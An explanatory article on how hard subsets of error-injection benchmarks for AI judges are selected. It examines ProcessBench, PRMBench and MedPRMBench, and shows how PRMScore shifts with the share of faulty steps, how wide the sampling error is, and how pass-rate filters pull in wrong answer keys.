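# Hard evaluation subsets built from injected reasoning errors: how they are selected and what they show about AI judges

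## Judges, reasoning traces and deliberately inserted errors

An AI judge is a model used to assess another model's output. Developers use judges to grade more answers than a human team could read and to supply the reward signal when they train new models, so it matters how often judges are wrong. A common way to measure this is to insert an error at a known place in a correct piece of reasoning and see whether the judge finds it. When judges find nearly all the errors, test builders often select the cases they expect to be hardest and report scores on this "hard subset" separately. Judges usually score lower on these cases, but how much we can learn about the judges from those scores depends on how the builders chose the cases.

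### Why judges look at steps as well as answers

A reasoning trace, or chain, is the numbered series of steps that leads from a question to a final answer. The easiest way to check a trace is to compare its answer with the answer key, but a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained a model to check proofs, makes this point and adds that a proof often has no numerical answer to compare.

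On hard problems, models often reach the right answer through faulty steps. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest Olympiad-level set. The exact rates are specific to the open models of 2024, but for every model in the study, solutions with correct answers were more likely to contain faulty steps when the problems were harder.

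Two kinds of model do this step-by-step judging. Developers train a process reward model (PRM) to score each step in a trace, and a threshold turns each score into a verdict of sound or faulty. A critic model is a general language model without this training, prompted to check the steps and identify the faulty ones. It can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which Zheng and colleagues think is why the better critics beat the PRMs of the time.

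A PRM also inherits the weaknesses of its training labels, which may be written by people or generated automatically. The Math-Shepherd method, for example, automatically rates a step by how often continuations from that step reach the right answer, so it rates a bad step as good if the answer usually comes out right anyway.

### An inserted error in a short trace

Error injection means editing a correct trace so that it contains a known error at a known step. For example, the trace might answer the following question. Five classes of 26 pupils and 8 teachers go on a trip. Each bus seats 40 people and costs 300 dollars to hire, and the school pays a single parking fee of 50 dollars. What does the transport cost?

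| Step | Clean chain | Corrupted chain, answer changes | Corrupted chain, answer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 26 = 130 pupils | 5 × 26 = 130 pupils | 5 × 26 = 130 pupils |
| 2 | 130 + 8 = 138 people | 130 + 8 = 138 people | 130 + 8 = 148 people (**faulty**) |
| 3 | 138 ÷ 40 = 3.45 busloads | 138 ÷ 40 = 3.45 busloads | 148 ÷ 40 = 3.7 busloads (**faulty**) |
| 4 | A part-filled bus is still a bus, so 4 buses | The nearest whole number is 3, so 3 buses (**faulty**) | A part-filled bus is still a bus, so 4 buses |
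| 5 | 4 × 300 = 1,200 dollars | 3 × 300 = 900 dollars (**faulty**) | 4 × 300 = 1,200 dollars |
| 6 | 1,200 + 50 = 1,250 dollars | 900 + 50 = 950 dollars (**faulty**) | 1,200 + 50 = 1,250 dollars |

In the chain that ends at 950 dollars, the editor inserted one error, at step 4. Steps 5 and 6 apply correct arithmetic to a wrong number. Whether they count as faulty is a matter of convention, and the labels here mark every step that states a false quantity. A judge that solves the problem itself gets 1,250, so it can detect an error from the final answer without checking any of the steps.

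The other corrupted chain contains no such hint. Its editor inserted an addition error at step 2, but after rounding, 148 people need four buses just as 138 do, so the answer is still 1,250. This property is called answer invariance. A judge can catch the error only by checking the steps.

### Two benchmarks that later work builds on

ProcessBench contains no injected errors. Zheng and colleagues had twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families solve problems from four mathematics test sets, ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. They then used one of these models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to re-divide all the solutions so that each paragraph held one complete step. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the earliest faulty step, using the reference solution. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth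 until three gave the same verdict, and discarded the solution if three never did. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions and kept 3,400. They concede that the discards may include some particularly hard problems.

In ProcessBench, a judge has to identify the first faulty step or report that there is none. The task stops at the first error because experts can disagree about how to judge later steps that depend on a wrong number, as with steps 5 and 6 of the 950-dollar chain.

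Labelling of this sort is slow and limits the builder to errors the models happened to make. To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) instead inserted errors deliberately. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K, an older collection in which people had labelled each step, and prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rewrite each one with an error of a given type. Because the builders chose the error types, they knew them in advance, and no expert had to search for the errors. The result was 6,216 problems with 83,456 labelled steps. Each problem has an average of 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are faulty.

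PRMBench has nine categories, eight of which are types of injected error. Two concern economy: steps that add nothing, and reasoning that circles back to where it started. Four concern soundness: claims that contradict established fact, contradictions between steps, rules applied outside the field where they hold, and false statements made with great confidence. Another two cover missing conditions and statements subtly altered so that they still look right. The ninth category consists of 165 correct alternative solutions, in which a judge should flag no errors. PRMBench counts redundant steps as faulty, even though they may be true.

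The labels are good but not perfect. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged a little over 92% of the edits correct and reasonable. If that sample is typical, up to about 500 of the 6,216 problems contain a doubtful edit.

In one PRMBench problem, which asks for a product of four cosine terms, a longer trace reaches the correct answer despite an inserted error. From step 8, the corrupted solution uses the formula for a sum of sines where it needs a product. Eight consecutive steps are labeled "faulty", but the final value of one eighth is correct. The Math-Shepherd PRM gave the first seven of those steps validity scores between 64 and 79 out of 100, not far below the 77 to 88 it gave the sound steps before them. The trace also shows a hazard of the method. It ends with the remark that "the mistake didn't change the value of x", although the solution's writer is supposed not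 to know about the mistake.

Later benchmarks have mostly extended these two designs. *Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also used GPT-4o to insert errors into verified traces, producing 2,995 cases that cover 20 error types. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) applies step-level checking to reasoning about sound recordings, as others had already done for images. The scores in the two original papers come from judges of 2024 and early 2025, so they do not indicate how well current judges perform.

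### Scoring a judge

Suppose a judge reads the bus chain whose answer is unchanged by the errors, and flags steps 2 and 4. It has caught the addition slip in step 2, missed the false figure in step 3 and wrongly objected to the rounding in step 4. Suppose it also makes the same objection to step 4 in the clean chain. The usual measures then give the following results.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
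|---|---|---|
| Error recall | Share of faulty steps that the judge flags | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| Correct-step acceptance | Share of sound steps that the judge leaves unflagged | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| F1 for faulty steps | Harmonic mean of precision (1 of the 2 flagged steps is faulty) and recall (1 of 2) | 50% |
| F1 for sound steps | Harmonic mean of precision (3 of the 4 unflagged steps are sound) and recall (3 of 4) | 75% |
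| PRMScore | Average of the two F1 scores | 62.5% |
| False alarms on clean chains | Share of clean chains in which the judge flags at least one step | 1 of 1, or 100% |

The harmonic mean of precision P and recall R is 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either is low. Song and colleagues define PRMScore with a weight on each F1 score. The table sets both weights to one half, following *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a medical benchmark of the same family.

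Error recall means little by itself, because a judge that flags every step has a recall of 100%. On the bus chain, that judge would get a PRMScore of 25%. A judge that flags nothing would get 40%, higher only because most of the steps are sound. A useless judge therefore scores above zero, by an amount that depends on the mix of sound and flawed steps in the test.

PRMs with similar PRMScores can also differ greatly in how well they screen out bad reasoning. In the PRMBench results, the two versions of a PRM called ReasonEval scored 60.0 and 60.5, but the smaller version accepted 95.5% of sound steps and caught 21.2% of faulty ones, while the larger accepted 79.1% and caught 48.4%.

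ProcessBench defines "F1" differently, as the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of faulty solutions in which the judge correctly identifies the first error, and the share of clean solutions that it passes as clean. The judge in the example correctly places the first error at step 2 but marks the clean chain as faulty, so its accuracies are 100% and 0%. Its ProcessBench F1 on this pair is therefore zero, compared with a PRMScore of 62.5% on the corrupted chain.

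### Why builders want a hard subset

A test built from easy errors no longer distinguishes between judges once they all find nearly every error. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a saturated benchmark as one on which the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark allows. If one judge misses four errors out of 200 and another misses seven, a fresh set of 200 could easily reverse their ranking.

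Scores on the two easier problem sets in ProcessBench suggest that judges have had little room to improve on them for some time. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, needed a judge for another purpose and first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 solutions from these sets. It located the first error exactly in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and passed 97 of 100 clean ones, for a ProcessBench F1 of about 91%. The judge was given the reference solution, which made the test easier than the standard one. OpenAI's o1-mini had already scored 93.2% and 88.9% on the two sets in 2024 without that help. The scores are too close, and the conditions too different, to rank the two models.

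*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most judges also exceed 90% accuracy on most conditions of JudgeReva, where they choose between a good answer and one with an injected error.

Builders could respond by writing new and nastier errors. It is cheaper to keep the hardest part of what they already have, and for that they need some sign of hardness that they can read off without running the judges under test. The hard subset of MedPRMBench combines four such signs, each of which works as a filter:

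- The pass-rate filter keeps only questions that a chosen "probe" model fails in every one of several attempts, on the theory that reasoning about a hard question is hard to check.
- The error-overlap filter keeps only chains in which each faulty step carries a single type of error, so that a judge cannot profit from two faults in the same place.
- The answer-invariance filter keeps only chains that still end at the original answer, which takes away the shortcut of comparing answers.
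- The severity filter ranks the remaining chains by a rule-based score for how much damage the error does and keeps the lowest, on the assumption that a mild error is also a subtle one, meaning one that is hard to notice.

The reasoning chain about school buses, with its inserted addition error, would get through the overlap and answer filters but fail on pass rate, because any current model can work out how many buses the school needs.

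## Statistical analysis: how a score can fall when the judge has not changed

MedPRMBench's test set has 6,500 chains of medical reasoning with injected errors, and the four filters reduce these to a hard subset of 700. The benchmark's builders scored nine leading models, prompted to act as judges, on both. Eight of the nine scored lower on the hard subset than on the full test set, and the average fall was 1.5 PRMScore points. The errors in the subset may be harder to spot, but PRMScore also depends on the proportion of steps that are faulty, which filtering chains can change unintentionally. A judge may therefore score lower even if it catches errors and accepts sound steps at the same rates as on the full set.

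### PRMScore as a function of the share of faulty steps

Three quantities determine PRMScore: the judge's error recall r, its correct-step acceptance a, and the share s of steps that are faulty. Faulty steps that the judge catches make up rs of all steps, and those it misses make up (1 − r)s. Sound steps that it accepts make up a(1 − s), and those it wrongly flags make up (1 − a)(1 − s). The F1 score for either class is twice the correct verdicts on that class, divided by the same quantity plus both kinds of mistake:

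- F1 for faulty steps = 2rs / [2rs + (1 − r)s + (1 − a)(1 − s)]
- F1 for sound steps = 2a(1 − s) / [2a(1 − s) + (1 − r)s + (1 − a)(1 − s)]

PRMScore is the average of recall and acceptance. For example, a judge might have 79% recall and 75% acceptance, close to the results of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best prompted judge on MedPRMBench.

| Share of faulty steps | Share of flags that are right | F1, faulty steps | F1, sound steps | PRMScore |
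|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 65% | 71.3 | 80.1 | 75.7 |
| 34% | 62% | 69.4 | 80.7 | 75.1 |
| 29% | 56% | 65.8 | 81.7 | 73.7 |
| 20% | 44% | 56.6 | 83.2 | 69.9 |

The judge is the same in every row. When 340 of 1,000 steps are faulty, it catches 269 errors and raises 165 false alarms. When only 200 are faulty, it catches 158 and raises 200 false alarms, because there are more sound steps to flag by mistake. A smaller share of its flags are correct, so the F1 for faulty steps drops steeply. The F1 for sound steps rises, but not enough to offset the drop.

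These effects apply to classifiers in general, not only to judges. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) derives how precision and the F scores vary with the ratio of positive to negative cases, and *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) notes that recall and the false-positive rate do not vary with it. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem for AI judges in *Balanced Accuracy*. They discuss macro-F1, which has the same formula as PRMScore.

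The effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. In PRMBench, where about 16% of the steps are faulty, Song and colleagues found that GPT-4o caught 58.2% of faulty steps and accepted 82.9% of sound ones, for a PRMScore of 66.8. Google's Gemini-2-thinking caught fewer faulty steps (49.8%) but accepted more sound ones (89.0%), and scored 68.8. The formulas above reproduce both scores to within about a tenth of a point. If 37% of the steps had been faulty, the same rates would have given GPT-4o 71.0 and Gemini 70.2. So PRMScores from different benchmarks are not comparable, and scores on a subset and its parent benchmark may not be either.

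### Could the mix explain the fall on the MedPRMBench subset?

The hard subset probably has a lower share of faulty steps. The severity filter keeps the 700 chains with the lowest severity scores among those that pass the other filters. The score is a weighted sum of three terms: how critical the affected step is for safety, a value for the type of error, and the fraction of steps affected, which has a weight of 0.35. Choosing the lowest scores therefore favors chains with few faulty steps. This term also seems to have a large influence on the score. When the MedPRMBench team, Zheng and colleagues, shifted its weight by 0.1, the severity score moved by 0.046 on average, compared with 0.024 for the safety term and 0.013 for the error type term.

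Two of the other filters probably have the same effect, because a chain with many faulty steps is more likely to have two error types in one step and to end in a different final answer.

To estimate how big a shift would be needed, we first need the share of faulty steps, s, in the full test set. Zheng and colleagues report an average of 3.3 faulty steps out of 9.6, or 34%, but that average includes training data. We can get a better figure for the test set from their control experiment, in which a model trained only on correct chains learned to call every step correct. Such a judge has a recall of 0 and an acceptance of 100%, so its PRMScore is (1 − s)/(2 − s). It scored 38.5, which implies that s is about 37%. As a check, combining 37% with GPT-5.4's published recall (79.0%) and acceptance (74.3%) gives a PRMScore of 75.3, compared with the published 75.4.

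For the judge in the table, a fall in the share of faulty steps from 34% to 29% lowers the score by 1.3 points before rounding, which is most of the 1.5-point average decline. The same calculation can be done for all nine judges. Recall is published for all of them, and acceptance, where it is not published, can be calculated from recall and PRMScore. If every judge kept its recall and acceptance while the share of faulty steps fell from 37% to 30%, the nine scores would fall by 1.5 points on average, which is the whole observed decline. In a chain of nine steps, that drop in share means about two-thirds of a faulty step fewer.

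However, the same calculation fails to predict the individual judges' scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 flags sound steps freely, so the shift to 30% should lower its score by 2.6 points, the most of any judge, but its score did not change. Gemini-3.1-Pro flags sparingly and should gain 0.4 points, but it lost 3.5, the most of any judge. A change in the mix therefore cannot be the full explanation unless chance played a large part. These errors may have been harder for Gemini to detect. At a share of 30%, a drop in its recall from 41.5% to about 34% would account for its score. DeepSeek-V3.2 could also have improved without its score changing, for example if its acceptance rose from about 56% to 60%.

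The mix is only a possible cause of the average decline, because Zheng and colleagues do not report the share of faulty steps in the subset, which might be close to 37%. Each record in the released test set lists its faulty steps, so anyone with the identifiers of the 700 chains, or the data needed to select them again, can count the share. With the judges' verdicts as well, they can compute recall and acceptance on the subset and put those rates into the formulas with s fixed at 37%. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on a different problem, uses a "calibrated F1" that also fixes the share of positive cases in advance. Any decline that remains after this adjustment comes from changes in what the judges catch and accept.

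### How precise is a score on 700 chains?

Some of the fall could also be luck. This is usually measured by the standard error, which is roughly how much the score on a random sample tends to differ from the score on the whole population. Zheng and colleagues give no error bars for the hard subset, but a rough estimate is possible.

Chains in the test set have 9.1 steps on average, so 700 of them contain about 6,400 steps. The standard error of PRMScore for the judge in the table would be about 0.6 points if the judge's verdicts on those steps were independent, but they are not. In one MedPRMBench chain, the corrupted text includes a made-up blood-test result at step 5 and uses it again at steps 8 and 9. A judge that accepts the result at step 5 will probably accept the later steps too, so the three verdicts provide less information than three verdicts on separate chains.

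*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard correction, which adds a term to the variance for how much scores in the same group move together. The size of the correction varies widely between tests. The corrected standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on a similar test called RACE-H.

If each chain has m steps and verdicts within a chain have correlation ρ, the correction multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. We do not know ρ for these judges, but physicians' labels in MedPRMBench may give a rough idea of its size. Pairs of physicians independently labelled 5,763 steps from 1,000 chains and agreed on 84.7% of them. Zheng and colleagues computed a confidence interval by resampling whole chains, and it is about 14% wider than it would be if the steps were independent, which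 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.06. The table below applies this and other values of ρ to a random set of 700 chains.

| Correlation of verdicts within a chain | Standard error of PRMScore | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent steps) | 0.6 | ±1.1 |
| 0.06 (as in the physicians' agreement) | 0.7 | ±1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | ±1.8 |
| 1 (each chain acts as a single observation) | 1.7 | ±3.4 |

A standard error of 0.7 to 0.9 points seems reasonable, though it would be larger if a judge's mistakes cluster more than disagreements between physicians do, which they may. A fall of 1.5 points by one judge would then be about two standard errors, near the limit of what a random draw of chains could produce. GPT-5.4's fall of 2.6 points is harder to attribute to chance, while DeepSeek-R1's fall of 0.2 points is too small to distinguish from chance.

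Rerunning the judges would do little to reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from which chains are in the test. When Zheng and colleagues ran four judges five times each on 800 questions, the standard deviation between runs was only 0.09 to 0.16 points. These runs also used a different answer format and a different selection of questions, and GPT-5.4 scored about 80.5 instead of 75.4. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored about 80 instead of 72.4. Both changes are several times larger than the decline on the hard subset, though neither model had changed.

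*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that the field has largely reported scores without error bars. Reported error bars also tend to be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines to be 40 to 60% too small.

### Nine judges on the same chains

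Eight judges' scores fell and one stayed the same, but this agreement is not necessarily confirmation. If each of the eight scores that changed were independently as likely to rise as to fall, the chance that all eight would fall would be 1 in 256.

But the nine judges were all scored on the same 700 chains. If those chains included, by chance, unusually many doubtful labels or awkwardly worded steps, most of the scores would fall together. Miller expects scores on the same questions to correlate even between unrelated models, because different models tend to find the same questions hard. Some of these judges are also related, since three come from DeepSeek and two from OpenAI.

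Suppose each judge's score has a standard error of 0.8 points. If the nine errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of about 0.27, and a fall of 1.5 points would be overwhelming evidence against chance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the value Miller uses in a worked example, the standard error of the average is 0.6, and the nine judges provide less evidence than two independent ones would. The average decline is still about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably not due to sampling chance alone, but the evidence is much weaker than a count of eight out of nine suggests.

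Adding more judges would reduce the noise specific to each judge but not the noise from the chains. To reduce that, the builders would need more chains, or a second hard subset made by the same rules from different questions.

Adding more judges or more chains would not remove the effect of the mix of faulty and correct steps either. If the selection rules lower the share of faulty steps, every subset built with those rules will have a lower share, and most judges will score lower on it. A very narrow confidence interval would then show only that the fall is reproducible.

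### Which filter caused the drop?

Even if the fall is real and survives the adjustment for the mix, we would still not know which filter was responsible. The four filters can be switched on or off in sixteen combinations, and Zheng and colleagues report PRMScores for only two, with no filters and with all four. Any one filter could have produced the whole decline, or one could have made the chains much harder while another made them easier.

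To measure how each filter affects the score, it is better to apply it alone to the full test set, and then separately to remove it alone from the complete set of four, than to add the filters one at a time. When filters are added one at a time, the result depends on the order, because the filters overlap. Chains with few faulty steps are more likely to keep their final answer, to have no overlapping errors and to get a low severity score, so the measured effect of whichever of these filters comes first will include the effect they share. If a filter lowers the score by two points when applied alone, but removing it from the four changes nothing, the other three already select much the same chains.

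This experiment would need no new model calls, because the judges have already labelled all 6,500 corrupted chains. It would only need a record of which chains pass which filter. The severity filter would need a fixed cut-off, because it currently takes the lowest 700 of whatever chains the other filters leave, so its threshold varies between combinations. The main drawback is lower precision. If a combination leaves only 200 chains, a standard error of 0.8 points would rise to 1.5.

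Each comparison also needs a matched control, because chains that pass a filter may differ from the rest in length, number of faulty steps, error type or source dataset. For every chain that passes, the analyst should pick one that fails the filter but is similar in these respects. If recall is still lower on the chains that pass, they are probably harder for some other reason.

The severity filter is a special case because its score includes the fraction of faulty steps. After matching on that fraction, the chains that pass and fail differ only in how critical the affected step is and how much weight the error type gets. If matching removes the decline in the judge's score, the decline came from the number of errors and had little to do with the low severity grades.

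Zheng and colleagues used a similar design elsewhere to test what different training examples contribute. They removed every training example with a given error type and trained a PRM on the rest. For comparison, they trained another PRM after removing the same number of examples, matched by source, severity, chain length and number of errors. Keeping the examples with neglected safety checks raised recall on that error type by 20.2 points. For skipped prerequisites, such as prescribing a drug without asking about allergies, the gain was 7.4 points.

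They caution that most of the examples contained more than one type of error, so the experiment measures the value of examples that include a type, not the value of the type alone. The same caution would apply to filters, because matching can only balance recorded attributes. The pass-rate filter in particular selects different questions, which may differ in ways the dataset does not record.

The experiment also shows why PRMScore is the wrong measure to track. The 20.2-point gain in recall on safety errors changed PRMScore by only 0.57 points, and the 7.4-point gain on prerequisites had no measurable effect on it. A filter could likewise make one kind of error much harder to detect while barely changing PRMScore.

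### What to report beside the aggregate

A report on a hard subset should at least give error recall and correct-step acceptance separately. In MedPRMBench, QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model from Alibaba, catches 85.7% of faulty steps but accepts only 15.9% of sound ones. Meditron3-8B, an open medical model, catches 9.7% of faulty steps and accepts 96.4% of sound ones. Their PRMScores are 39.0 and 46.8. As with the two ReasonEval models, readers could not tell from these scores that one weak judge rejects most steps while the other accepts nearly all of them.

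A change in the share of faulty steps can also make the same subset appear harder for one judge and easier for another. If the share fell from 37% to 30% and nothing else changed, QwQ-32B's score would drop by 3.6 points to about 35.5, while Meditron3-8B's would rise by 2.3 points to about 49.

Collot and colleagues recommend replacing the aggregate with balanced accuracy, the plain average of recall and acceptance, which does not depend on the mix of cases. It describes QwQ-32B and Meditron3-8B more fairly, scoring them at 50.8% and about 53%, where guessing would get 50%. In one of their examples, 8.3% of cases violate a safety rule. A judge that catches 57% of these violations gets a higher macro-F1 than one that catches 76%, but a lower balanced accuracy.

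The advantage is smaller on average than this example suggests. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, where the goal was to rank other models by how often they misbehave. Balanced accuracy picked the best judge 75.2% of the time, and macro-F1 70.7%. Balanced accuracy is a reasonable headline number for a hard subset, but it also gives the same score to a judge that flags everything and one that flags nothing, so the two rates are still needed.

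False alarms on clean chains need to be reported separately, because how often a judge accepts sound steps in corrupted chains is a poor guide to them. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on their own data accepts 95.2% of the sound steps in corrupted chains. If it rejected the other 4.8% at random, and did the same in clean chains, about a third of the clean chains would contain a false alarm, but only 2.0% do. Most of its mistaken objections evidently occur in chains that contain an error, which is much less troubling.

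The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Zheng and colleagues trained the PRM on data that physicians had not reviewed, acceptance within corrupted chains rose from 94.3% to 96.3%, averaged over three training runs. The share of clean chains with a false alarm also rose, from 2.1% to 5.6%. A hard subset made only of corrupted chains would not have shown this increase in false alarms.

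Differences between judges' scores need paired confidence intervals because all the judges read the same chains, so part of the sampling error affects them equally and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Miller gives formulas for scores that are simple averages over questions. PRMScore is not such an average, so the practical method is to draw whole chains at random with replacement, recompute both judges' scores on each resample, and measure how much the difference varies.

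With a standard error of 0.8 points for each judge's score and a correlation of 0.5 between the two judges' results, the difference between their scores also has a standard error of 0.8 points, compared with 1.1 for an unpaired comparison. On the hard subset, GPT-5.4 scores 72.8 and GPT-5.2 scores 72.5. Even with a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of that 0.3-point difference would be about 0.5, so results on this subset are not enough to determine which judge is better.

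## Filtering by pass rate: question difficulty and wrong answer keys

The pass-rate filter is applied to questions, regardless of the reasoning chains written about them. For MedPRMBench, Zheng and colleagues put each question to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, eight times and compared its answers with the answer key. They excluded any question that the model got right more than half the time. The hard subset contains only "zero-pass" questions, which the model got wrong all eight times.

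The filter is meant to pick questions whose solutions are hard to check, but a model can also fail a question eight times through bad luck or because the answer key is wrong.

### Solving difficulty and judging difficulty

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured both kinds of difficulty on the same questions. They had 15 models (14 open ones and GPT-4o) answer each of 4,444 questions in mathematics, college-level knowledge and verbal reasoning 64 times. They defined a question's difficulty by the average pass rate across all 15 models. Each model then judged solutions from all the models as right or wrong. Each question's sample had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions where possible, so the mix should have had little effect on the results.

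As questions became harder, judges accepted fewer of the correct solutions, but how many wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that judges tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution, and on hard questions their own answer is often wrong. In 39.1% of the cases where a judge rejected a correct solution to a hard question, its written reasoning contained a mistake in solving the question.

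The flat trend for wrong solutions may hide a loss of skill. A judge that gets the question wrong itself will often reject a wrong solution because the two answers differ. Its verdict then counts as correct even though it has not found the error. ProcessBench gives no credit for such a verdict because it requires the judge to identify the first faulty step, and scores on ProcessBench do fall as questions get harder.

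| Problem set | Right-answer solutions with a faulty step | Faulty solutions on which the first three annotators agreed | GPT-4o, F1 | o1-mini, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 66.7% | 79.2 | 93.2 |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 59.4% | 63.6 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 51.4 | 87.2 |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 51.8% | 47.8% | 53.5 | 82.4 |

Faulty solutions are also longer in the harder sets, averaging 8.6 steps in Omni-MATH compared with 5.3 in GSM8K, so a judge has more steps to choose from. The labels in the harder sets are less certain too, since the annotators disagreed more often. Zheng and colleagues, who built ProcessBench, gave the annotators reference solutions because the annotators had hesitated over steps when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves.

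Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that judges were more accurate on tasks that were easier for models to solve. Part of this correlation is automatic, because even a judge that accepts every solution will be right more often on easy tasks, where more solutions are correct. Their comparison between subjects may be more relevant to medicine. Relative to how hard the tasks were to solve, judges did better on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions of specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

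Whether a judge misses an error seems to depend more on which model wrote the solution than on the question. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. This comparison used only questions on which every model produced at least one wrong solution. The weaker models' solutions more often contained surface errors such as self-contradictions, while stronger models tended to carry an early mistake through consistently.

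This weakens the case for the filter. In naturally written solutions, the errors on hard questions include ones made by strong models, and those errors are hard to find. With error injection, an editing model writes the error, and it can put the same obvious mistake into the solution to a hard question as into the solution to an easy one. None of these studies inserted errors, so they do not show that injected errors are harder to find in solutions to zero-pass questions.

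Hard questions may also make it harder to tell judges apart. Zhou and colleagues found that on questions of medium difficulty, a judge's balanced accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve questions (correlation above 0.9). On hard mathematics questions, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, and on hard questions in the other two subjects it hardly rose. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) likewise suggests that checking solutions to complex problems may not require models as large as those needed to solve them.

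The judges in these experiments were mostly open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the exact rates are out of date. The reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues tried also accepted fewer correct solutions on harder questions, but the pattern for wrong solutions changed.

### Faulty steps behind right answers

ProcessBench reports that solutions to hard problems often reach the right answer despite faulty steps. It is therefore reasonable to test judges on such solutions, which builders select when they combine the pass-rate filter with the answer-invariance filter.

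The same figures cast doubt on the clean chains. For medical questions without an expert-written explanation, MedPRMBench used Gemini-3-Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 in turn, with up to five attempts in all, and kept the first chain that reached the answer in the key. This check is weakest on hard questions, where a right answer is poor evidence that the steps are sound. If a natural error passes the check and no reviewer catches it, it is still labeled "sound" after the editor adds a deliberate error elsewhere in the chain. A judge that flags the natural error loses points for a false alarm.

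We cannot use the ProcessBench rates to estimate how often this happens when newer models answer medical questions.

### What eight failures can establish

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a pass rate. If the attempts are independent and the probe model answers a question correctly with probability p, it fails all eight with probability (1 − p)⁸. The table compares this with the probability of failing all 64 attempts, the number Zhou and colleagues used.

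| True pass rate | Probability of 8 failures in 8 | Probability of 64 failures in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.001 |
| 20% | 0.17 | below 0.001 |
| 30% | 0.06 | below 0.001 |

At the usual 95% confidence level, eight failures rule out only pass rates above about 31%. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of questions with true pass rates of 0%, 10% and 20%. About 37% of the questions selected by the filter would be ones the probe can sometimes answer. If the builders ran the probe eight more times, it would answer more than half of the selected 10% questions at least once. The filter is still useful despite this noise, because questions with no observed passes are harder for the probe on average.

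Many medical exam questions are multiple-choice, so a probe can sometimes answer correctly by guessing. A probe that guessed at random among four options would fail eight times in a row only 10% of the time. (With ten options, which some of the source questions have, it would be 43%.) So when a probe fails a four-option question all eight times, it probably keeps choosing a particular wrong option. The question may mislead the probe in the same way each time, or the probe may be right and the answer key wrong.

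### How wrong keys accumulate

When the answer key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure. An easy question can therefore look impossible, and the better the probe is at the subject, the more consistently it fails.

To illustrate with invented rates, suppose 5% of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys, and the probe fails all eight attempts on 80% of these but on only 10% of the rest.

| | Sound key | Wrong key |
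|---|---|---|
| Questions in the pool | 950 | 50 |
| Share failed eight times | 10% | 80% |
| Questions selected | 95 | 40 |

Of the 135 selected questions, 40 (about 30%) have wrong answer keys, six times the rate in the pool. This share depends heavily on how good the probe is. If the probe failed 30% of the sound questions on every attempt, wrong keys would make up 12% of the selection. If it failed only 2% of them, the share would be 68%.

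MedPRMBench's method for generating chains probably removes some questions with wrong answer keys, because one of the three models has to reach the answer in the key. But five attempts are allowed, and if each had a 10% chance of matching the wrong key, 41% of the wrongly keyed questions would still get a chain. Each of those chains would argue for a wrong answer, so at least one of its supposedly sound steps would be faulty.

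A good judge would flag the faulty step, which would lower its correct-step acceptance. Natural errors in the clean chains would also lower it, as would the judge's own mistakes in solving hard questions. If the inserted errors were only harder to notice, error recall would fall instead. This is another reason to report the two rates separately.

### What audits have found

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. As part of the selection, its builders tested submitted questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts audit the whole set. The experts confirmed 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689.

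Some corrections changed only the explanation, which does not affect scores. We can use the change in accuracy to estimate how many changed the question or the answer key. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on text-only questions where the experts had changed either, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on all text-only questions. If the changed questions account for the whole gain, they make up about a quarter of the text-only set.

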